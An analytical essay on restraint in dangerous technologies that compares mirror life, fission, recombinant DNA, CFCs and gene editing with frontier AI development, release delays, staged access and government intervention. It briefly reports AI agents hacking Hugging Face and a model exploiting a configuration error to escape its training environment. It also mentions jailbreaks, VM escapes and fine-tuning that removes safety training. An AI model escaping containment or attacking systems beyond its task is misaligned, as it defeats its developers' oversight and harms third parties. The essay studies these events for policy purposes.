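Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report. Several had considered creating them a long-term research goal but abandoned it when they analysed the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They still wanted to work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and could make longer-lasting drugs.

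The scientists acted unusually early. They estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts it at ten to 30 years. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Russian-language news site kz24.news, reports that in 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued their own warning and experts met in Singapore in September to discuss the subject. According to the same article, British government advisers raised a doubt, because the mirrored structure that helps a bacterium evade the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells.

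Agreement has not yet produced a working system of control. *Mirror life research trajectories*, a project description from the American research organisation RAND, notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict. RAND's proposed strategy, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because there may be few warning signs and no way to undo the harm. The strategy recommends openness and cooperation with China, because the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work. Some laboratories have said they want to build a mirror cell.

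Nobody can make mirror life yet, so its absence is no evidence that the warning has worked. Researchers who might have built it have changed their minds, which is better evidence, but the harder test will come when the work is cheap and somebody expects to profit from it.

### Why some attempts lasted

| Case | Who could do the work | Could outsiders see a breach? | Money at stake | Substitute | Enforcement | Result |
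|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Two groups for the key experiment in 1939 | Yes, if it was a publication | Research funding | None | None in 1939; journal editors in 1940 | Failed in 1939, largely worked in America from 1940 |
| Recombinant DNA | A few laboratories, then many | Rarely | Little in 1974, much more from 1976 | Safer genes and weakened bacteria | Main research funder | Pause held; at least one later breach of the rules |
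| CFCs | A few large companies | Yes, from air samples | About 2% of DuPont's revenue | Yes, but more expensive | Treaty and national laws | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Genome editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Only if somebody revealed it | Little in 2015, now growing | Embryo testing in most cases | Laws in many countries | Births in 2018 |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Probably not early on | Little | Individual mirror molecules | None specific to it | Too early to judge |

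Even a small group of developers could fail to coordinate. Fission research in 1939 had the fewest developers of these technologies, but their agreement to keep results secret ended when Joliot refused to take part. Szilard argued that Columbia should stay silent anyway, because it would then know Joliot's results while Joliot would not know Columbia's, and Joliot would eventually have to cooperate. Fermi saw no point in keeping a secret that was already out, and George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless.

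The harm from one breach matters as much as the number of people who could commit it. A company that secretly makes CFCs damages the ozone layer roughly in proportion to the amount that escapes, and the treaty still protects the rest of the layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But publishing one discovery or releasing one self-reproducing organism can undo everyone else's restraint.

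Enforcement helped most when the enforcer controlled something developers needed. The NIH controlled grants, journal editors controlled publication, and the Montreal Protocol's members controlled access to their markets. The threat of prison has not ended commercial interest in embryo editing, although it may have deterred people who never announced their plans.

Restraint was easier when developers had a substitute for what they gave up. Genentech could pursue insulin without natural human DNA, and DuPont could continue to sell coolants. The physicists had no comparable substitute for publishing. Szilard later suggested extra pay for young scientists who gave up publications, but the government committee he wrote to did not act on the idea.

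These explanations are plausible, but five cases are too few to show how much each feature mattered. Several features changed together, and so did people's beliefs about the danger. The physicists accepted censorship in June 1940 as Germany defeated France, and DuPont changed course as the evidence on ozone grew stronger. Restraint in recombinant DNA research might have been much harder to achieve if the first experiments had been very profitable.

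### The cases history misses

Successful restraint is easy to overlook. If a researcher quietly drops an idea for a dangerous experiment, there may be no paper, accident or court case for a historian to find. Weart could reconstruct the secrecy of 1940 because participants kept their letters and gave interviews decades later.

Restraint can seem less successful than it is if historians find a larger share of its failures than of its successes. Suppose developers try to hold back 100 technologies and succeed with half of them. If historians find 90% of the failures but only 30% of the successes, they will know of 45 failures and 15 successes, an apparent success rate of 25% rather than the true 50%.

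The same problem affects the historical argument in *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. Japan limited technology for centuries, but its limits are a famous example of failure because American warships ended them. A society that avoided some technology without ever facing such a challenge would attract less attention.

Other biases have the opposite effect and can make restraint look more successful than it was. People often cite Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol because they succeeded, while many ignored calls for restraint are now forgotten. Breaches can also stay hidden. The UCSF case came to light through a rumour, so the belief that every scientist observed the 1974 moratorium depends partly on nobody having reported otherwise. Some apparent successes may also involve technologies that nobody much wanted.

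A fairer test would list every technology that experts considered dangerous at a given date and follow all of them, including the dull cases. Even that test would miss the ideas that researchers kept to themselves. The five histories are therefore better evidence about how restraint fails or lasts than about how often it succeeds.

### How AI compares

AI has some of the features that helped in earlier cases. Only a few companies train the most capable models, far fewer than the laboratories that can edit genes. These companies may still overestimate their competition, as Joliot's group did. Existing models are also a partial substitute for new ones, since customers have yet to make full use of them. But a company that sells an older model can lose customers to a rival with a better one, just as an early substitute for CFCs would have struggled while CFCs were legal.

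Outsiders could detect breaches of some types of restraint more easily than others. They would notice if a company released a model it had promised to hold back. They would find it much harder to tell whether the company was training a new model or using one for research, and no equivalent of an air sample exists for detecting either activity. Some breaches would also do more lasting damage. A company that trains slightly faster than agreed gains a limited advantage, and others can respond. A company that publishes a powerful model's weights or a crucial training method cannot take them back, which was also true of publishing fission research.

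Commercial interests are the largest difference between AI and the scientific cases. Berg doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar approach could settle newer disputes, partly because economic self-interest complicated many of them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. DuPont is a partial exception, but regulation was about to create a market for its substitutes, and CFCs were a small part of its business, whereas frontier AI is almost the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI.

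No one now has the influence over AI companies that the NIH had over biologists. The NIH could withdraw its grants and gained nothing from a faster race to copy genes. AI companies get much of their money from investors and customers, who often benefit when a better model arrives sooner. Governments could take on the NIH's role through laws or control of computer chips. But when Homeland Security Newswire made its comparison in September 2026, President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

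## How much time can one developer gain by holding back?

A developer can hold back on its own even when no authority can impose a slowdown. The time this gains for everyone else depends mostly on the developer's lead.

### The arithmetic of a lead

The public gets a new capability when the first developer releases it. Suppose developer A finishes a model in January and its closest rival, B, will finish an equally good one in April. If A waits one month before release, the public gets the capability one month later than it could have. If A waits six months, B releases its own model in April and the delay is only three months. In general,

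delay to the world = A's wait or A's lead, whichever is shorter

This assumes that B carries on as before. B might instead work faster because it sees a chance to be first, or slow down because A is no longer pressing it. The table shows what happens if A is willing to wait six months.

| What B does | Delay to the world |
|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 3 months |
| Works 50% faster | 2 months |
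| Works at half speed | 6 months |
| Finishes on time, then waits two months itself | 5 months |

A third developer can undo the larger gains. If C is four months behind A and does not slow down, the delay cannot exceed four months, whatever B does.

Dario Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic* that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Claude came out in March 2023, so Anthropic could have released it around September 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If the two products were roughly equivalent, Anthropic's delay kept this kind of chatbot from the public for two or three months. After that, the public had ChatGPT, and the delay mainly kept Anthropic out of the market.

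The time gained also depends on whether A stops releasing models or stops developing them. If A withholds a finished model but keeps training the next one, it keeps its technical lead and can withhold every model for up to three months. Each release then comes three months later than it would have, but the delays do not accumulate, so public capability grows as fast as before. If A stops development instead, B catches up after three months, and waiting longer gains the world no more time.

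### What shortens a lead

A rival can catch up faster once it knows that something is possible. Joliot's neutron figures had this effect in 1939, although they did not explain how to build a bomb. An AI company reveals similar information when it announces a powerful model but withholds it. Silence would protect its lead better, but would leave the public unaware of the danger.

Publications and departing staff pass on a developer's methods. Anthropic's founders learned to build large language models at OpenAI, and a company can't take back that kind of knowledge when people leave. Companies can try to publish safety methods and keep training methods secret, but the two overlap, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

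Falling training costs let poorer rivals catch up. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or about a factor of four each year. Amodei gave the same annual figure in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. At that rate, a rival with a quarter of the leader's budget could afford to match today's model in a year, and a rival with a tenth of it could do so in about 20 months. Both cost estimates date from before AI systems did much AI research, so costs may now be falling faster.

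AI's help with research can shorten or lengthen a lead. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's use of AI probably caused around 80% of the speed-up. If every company doubles its speed, a rival can close a gap in three months that used to take six, but if only the leader speeds up, its lead grows.

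For Chinese developers, distillation may matter most, since the Institute for Progress estimates that it halves the lead that computing power alone would give American companies. Holding back a model prevents followers from distilling it, because they cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use, but they can still distil other companies' released models. One reader's impression, rather than a measurement, is that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result (RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's 2026 LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

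Anyone who steals a model's weights can end the developer's lead on that model at once, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Time spent on security can therefore save more of the lead than it uses. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a rival that might steal its weights, and six weeks of security work would make theft impossible. The work would leave a lead of about seven and a half months. Without it, the expected lead would be shorter than that if the chance of theft were above roughly 15%.

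The lead over open-weight models matters separately because their developers cannot enforce safeguards on downloaded copies. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Epoch AI's average lag of about seven months for Chinese models is a rough guide. It suggests that an American company that releases a capability with safeguards has about seven months before people can download something similar without them. Releasing later does not lengthen that period unless Chinese developers need the company's outputs to catch up. If they would match the capability on the same date anyway, a two-month wait cuts the period from seven months to five.

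### Anthropic's six-week delay

When Anthropic postponed pretraining until January 2027, it delayed development rather than the release of a finished model. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He adds that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

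The company is using the time to protect its models and research from theft. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from teams that train and run models, and is now moving more than 100 others. If these employees stay there after January, the transfers could slow capability research for longer than the delay lasts.

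The delay applies to pretraining, so Anthropic can still improve and sell models that have passed that stage. Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. But Anthropic has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. It will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

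Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the gaps between American frontier companies are so short. Comparing the delay with those gaps is a good way to judge how much ground Anthropic could lose, but not how much time the world gains. If Anthropic is three months ahead, the next advance may come six weeks later. If it is one month ahead, the world gains a month and Anthropic falls about two weeks behind. If a rival is level with Anthropic and carries on, the world gains no time.

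### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's other new rule makes it wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The rule currently has little effect on pace because researchers can use the previous model while they wait. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, they could have done 14 days' work in just under 12, so the wait delays them by a little over two days. If the new model made them three times as fast, the wait would delay them by more than nine days.

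The rule would matter more if models could build their successors without people. Each model would have to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, which would still allow a very high number of successive models, about 26 a year, however quickly the company trained them. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would allow only four to six. Global News sees the gap between his recommendation and Anthropic's own rule as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei replies that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

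### Can outsiders check?

The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Anthropic is the only source for the original November date, and it alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start. However, the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes the company did delay something.

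The prospectus does not show whether the delay changed much. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later training stages anyway. Jacob Young replies that Amodei has made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. This is a good argument against an outright lie, but it is weaker if the November date was a loose target, because employees could honestly disagree about whether Anthropic had delayed anything.

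The 14-day rule has a similar problem, since Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. For example, a model that finds errors in training code could make the next system both safer and more capable. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that he does not say whether anyone checks the 14 days or records which tasks used the new model. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have access similar to an employee's. They could check both commitments if the company gave them its training dates in advance and a record of how it uses each new model.

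### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted some of its training twice in 2026. The first followed an incident in July, when AI agents that the company was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

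By September OpenAI was training its frontier models in an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web. On 20 September a model exploited a configuration error to find a way out, and OpenAI paused frontier training again. The company gave this account in a statement of 23 October, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, and published *Securing our frontier model training environment* the same day. It had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

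During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from the virtual machines meant to contain them, and the company strengthened its defences. Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's security. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

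Even a developer with no lead over its rivals can get the main benefit of these pauses, which is to reduce the danger from its own systems. If OpenAI's agents cannot reach the internet from their training environment, they cannot attack other people's computers from there, whatever OpenAI's rivals are doing. It is also easier to decide when to resume if the pause is meant to fix a specific fault. OpenAI could test whether its agents still had an easy way out of the training environment, whereas nobody has a comparable test for whether a model's alignment is good enough.

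Some of the costs continue after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also says it slows releases when it needs more time for safety, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back.

A developer's pause can gain more time if its rivals pause too. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI were level and no one else was close. Anthropic's six weeks alone would gain the world no time. If OpenAI's two pauses, which totaled 25 days, also delayed its next model by 25 days, the world would gain about three and a half weeks. That estimate is probably too high, since OpenAI paused only part of its work. The companies did not need a formal agreement to do this. *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, a forum discussion, quotes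 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

### Should a cautious leader wait?

If a developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals goes ahead, its own system may cause a disaster, but if it waits, a less careful company may get there first. RogerDearnaley gives the example of a developer that expects an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if somebody else does. On those numbers, stopping for good would be a mistake.

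A short wait could still be worthwhile. Suppose a few more months of safety work would raise the developer's own chance of success from 80% to 85%. Waiting is then better if the chance that a rival overtakes it in the meantime is below 20%. At exactly 20%, the chance of success is 85% if the developer keeps its lead and 60% if it is overtaken, which averages to 80%, the same as going ahead immediately. The developer should be willing to use some of its lead for safety work, and should stop waiting when the risk of losing first place outweighs the benefit of another month of research.

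The main weakness of this reasoning is that the developer is judging itself. If two companies each give themselves 80% and the other 60%, at least one of them is wrong, but both have a reason to hurry. Staff who have spent years building a system may also find it easy to believe that the world is safer if they finish first.

### How staying ahead speeds up everyone

A developer must get ahead before it can use its lead to slow down, but getting ahead has a downside. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The leader's products show investors and competitors what is possible, and rivals spend more to keep up.

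Suppose that over three years a careful company's presence at the frontier causes the whole field to reach dangerous capabilities six months sooner. The company then uses a three-month lead to delay the last step, so the world has lost three months overall. This can still be a net benefit if a month of safety research at the end is more than twice as useful as a month earlier on. Amodei's view that researchers could do little with a pause in 2023 supports the idea that late months are much more useful, but it does not show that the acceleration was as small as six months. Nobody has measured the acceleration, because that would require knowing how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

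According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is evidence that Anthropic will give up some of a lead when it has one, though it comes from the company itself.

A company in second place can also reduce the time available for caution. If the closest rival is nine months behind, a careful leader can delay a capability by up to nine months. If a new company then takes second place, three months behind the leader, the longest useful delay falls to three months, unless the newcomer is willing to wait too.

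## Can a developer decide who gets a technology first and for what?

A lead of a few months gives a developer little control over when a technology arrives, but it can let the developer decide who gets the technology first. The developer can also set conditions on use, which may outlast its lead. Both kinds of control depend on what the developer can still enforce once others have access.

### GPT-2, a model released in four steps

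In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it published only a small version. Over the next nine months it published three larger ones, ending with the full model. The table gives each version's size in parameters (also called weights).

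| Date in 2019 | Version released | What other groups did around then |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Researchers in Seattle built Grover, a model about as large as the full GPT-2 |
| 20 August | 774 million | Two recent Brown University graduates released a full-size replica two days later |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | The software company Salesforce had released a slightly larger model in September |

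Between steps, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let researchers at four institutions study the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, describes the results. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because the difference was so small. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. On public forums, OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no direct evidence of it.

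By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The two graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their replica with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The public had a rough equivalent of the full model after six months, so OpenAI gained little from its last eleven weeks of waiting.

The computer scientist Bau (2026) recalls that withholding GPT-2 felt like theatre, because the model turned out to be harmless and OpenAI had nothing at stake. OpenAI could not have known in February 2019 that the model would prove harmless, so the lack of harm does not show that the caution was foolish. But publishing the weights at every step of the release was a flaw that would have mattered with a more dangerous model, because OpenAI could have withheld the next version but could not have recalled the ones already published.

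### Why cyber defenders got Claude Mythos Preview first

Seven years later Anthropic withheld a model whose dangers were easier to demonstrate. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). It built Claude Mythos Preview for general use, but the model's skill with code also made it better than all but the most expert people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several flaws the model found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

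Attackers and defenders can both use the ability to find software flaws, so it matters who gets it first. If a software company finds a flaw before attackers do, it can release a repair, and attackers can't use the flaw against machines that install it. Anthropic's security researchers expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will be able to fix bugs before they ship new code. In the short run, attackers could gain more if AI companies release such models carelessly. Anthropic also expected other companies to build similar models soon. If it had kept its own model from everyone, defenders would have been no better prepared when those models arrived.

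On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave model access to 11 other large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 smaller or more specialised ones that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. It also gave $4 million to groups that support the security of open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it.

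In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and health care. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic did not release a Mythos-class model to the general public until 9 June, about four months after it first had such models and nine weeks after it announced Glasswing. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that it blocks high-risk requests about biology and cybersecurity, and that an older, weaker model answers most of them instead. In Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions never switched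 to the older model. Vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards in selected areas, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

Anthropic did not fully control access even during the restricted period. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. If a group like that had copied the weights instead of just using the model, Anthropic could not have revoked its access.

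### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as a weaker Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version.

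Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. An update that Anthropic published that day gives the number of serious flaws at each stage:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and this severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some nobody had checked | 530 |
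| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs because maintainers do not always announce them. But the company acknowledges that the low number also reflects a real problem. Repairing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

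Companies that own their code can act faster than volunteer maintainers. Customers of a new Anthropic security tool repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model weaker than Mythos Preview. Early access therefore probably helped large software companies more than it helped volunteers. More money might have helped the volunteers more than another month of exclusive access.

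Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, but Fable 5 was released only 63 days after Glasswing launched. A maintainer who received a report on the first day of Glasswing could still have had nearly four weeks left to repair the flaw at the release. Fable 5's safeguards had to protect users of any software still unrepaired.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objects that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to judge its figures. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Independent firms did most of the checking in the open-source sample, and about 91% of the suspected flaws they and Anthropic examined were real. This is good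 evidence that Mythos found many real flaws, but it does not show how many another model would have missed.

How much time defenders gained depends on how soon other models matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports that, according to sceptics, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity tests and was launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI still considers Mythos a major advance in developing exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to break into a system. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploits. By that measure, defenders had a head start of about six months from the launch of Glasswing. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and GLM-5.3 came close on this one skill after four months.

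### What the delay cost

Amodei replied on 21 October to criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but hurt Anthropic commercially. One was the delay of the Mythos models, which he thought had lost Anthropic much of its lead. Constantin reports that the list also included Anthropic's biological safeguards, whose strictness rivals sometimes use as a selling point against the company.

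How much the delay hurt customers is harder to estimate. A hospital that wanted to analyse medical records with the model had to wait four months because the same model was good at breaking into computers. Anthropic could have avoided some of this delay with Fable 5's safeguards in February, since they let most users have the model's other abilities without its most dangerous ones. Better safeguards can therefore shorten a delay as well as make the release safer.

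Limited access also gave one company great power. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* cites the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now held powerful ways to attack almost every well-known software project. No public authority had chosen who would receive protection first. Limiting access made Anthropic's weights more valuable to thieves, too. These problems would exist with any developer that withheld such a model. A wider release would have reduced the company's power only by giving the same power to many others, including criminals.

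Anthropic has since made limited access a regular part of its business. In October it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply for fewer restrictions on its most capable models.

### Conditions in a licence

A developer can license a technology to influence both who gets it and what they do with it. A licence is a contract that lets someone use a patented invention or another protected product on certain conditions. If the user breaks those conditions, the owner can end the licence and go to court.

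The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that holds important patents on CRISPR gene editing, has used licences in this way. In 2016 it licensed the technology to the agricultural company Monsanto but ruled out three uses:

- gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population
- sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every season
- research intended to bring tobacco products to market

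The institute also excludes heritable editing of human embryos. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) discusses such license terms as a way for patent owners to govern a technology when the law has not caught up.

These terms work best against a large company that needs secure legal rights before it invests in a product. They are less effective against a scientist who works in secret, and patents did not stop He Jiankui from editing human embryos in 2018. Patents also apply only in the countries that grant them and generally expire 20 years after the application. The University of California and its partners hold competing CRISPR patents, so the Broad Institute cannot set the terms for the whole field. It is also unclear how much the terms changed Monsanto's behaviour, since the company may never have planned to do what they forbid.

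An AI developer that runs its model on its own computers, or on a cloud provider's, can enforce its terms more directly by checking requests as they arrive, refusing some, and closing the accounts of customers who break the rules. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. However, some customers do not want an AI company to store their data.

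### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer loses control over who uses a model and for what when it publishes the model's weights. It can still attach a licence, but it cannot see how people use their copies or switch those copies off. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model for military use, which Meta's terms prohibited. Meta said the use was unauthorised but had few ways to stop it.

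Users can also remove the safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid most of the safety training of one of Meta's models for less than $200 by training it a little further on examples of harmful requests and compliant answers.

A limited release of model weights can become a public one. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but about a week later somebody posted the weights on an online forum. Kembery expects control to become even harder as models that run on modest equipment grow more capable, because regulators can more easily watch a few large data centres than many small computers.

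Open weights let independent researchers examine a model in detail, which helps safety research, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. A developer that wants these benefits can still introduce a model gradually by offering it first as an online service and publishing the weights only after seeing how people use it. The developer then knows more about the model before taking a step it can't reverse.

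### When a government overrules the developer

The ability to withdraw a model also gives governments a way to intervene. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic gives its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

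Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration and thought it revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, developers could release almost no new frontier models.

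On 26 June, officials allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. For the next four days, the government had the final say over who got the technology first. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI did so at first. This was formally a request, but officials had already shown, by restricting Anthropic's models, that they could act without a company's consent.

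Amodei accepts government power over releases in principle. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but the law would have to guard against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Anthropic complained that officials gave no detailed reasons for the June order and followed no such process. It is difficult to judge from outside whether the order was justified, because the government's letter did not explain its concern and most of the technical detail comes from the company the order restricted.

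### The Pentagon dispute

Governments can also demand uses that a developer refuses. During talks over a $200 million contract, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor. After the dispute became public in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred it from government contracts, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

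Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation. On 27 August she ruled that the government had acted illegally. According to TechSpot, she found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic because it had publicly criticised their plans. She ordered the government to withdraw the directives that blacklisted the company.

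Lin's ruling did not settle the matter. Anthropic was also fighting a designation under a different law. An appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions while it considered that case. After Lin's ruling, a senior Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the department and its suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Observers expected the government to appeal the ruling.

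Even a complete victory in court would not give Anthropic control over how the military uses AI. When Lin first ruled in March, she said that the government was free to stop using the company's products but could not punish Anthropic for its opinions, DW reports. The Pentagon went ahead with plans to replace Anthropic's products, and if another supplier accepts the uses that Anthropic refused, the refusal changes which company's model the military uses for them. The refusal could still delay those uses if Claude is better at them or expensive to replace. It also brought the question of what the military should do with AI before the public and the courts.

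### Do early choices last?

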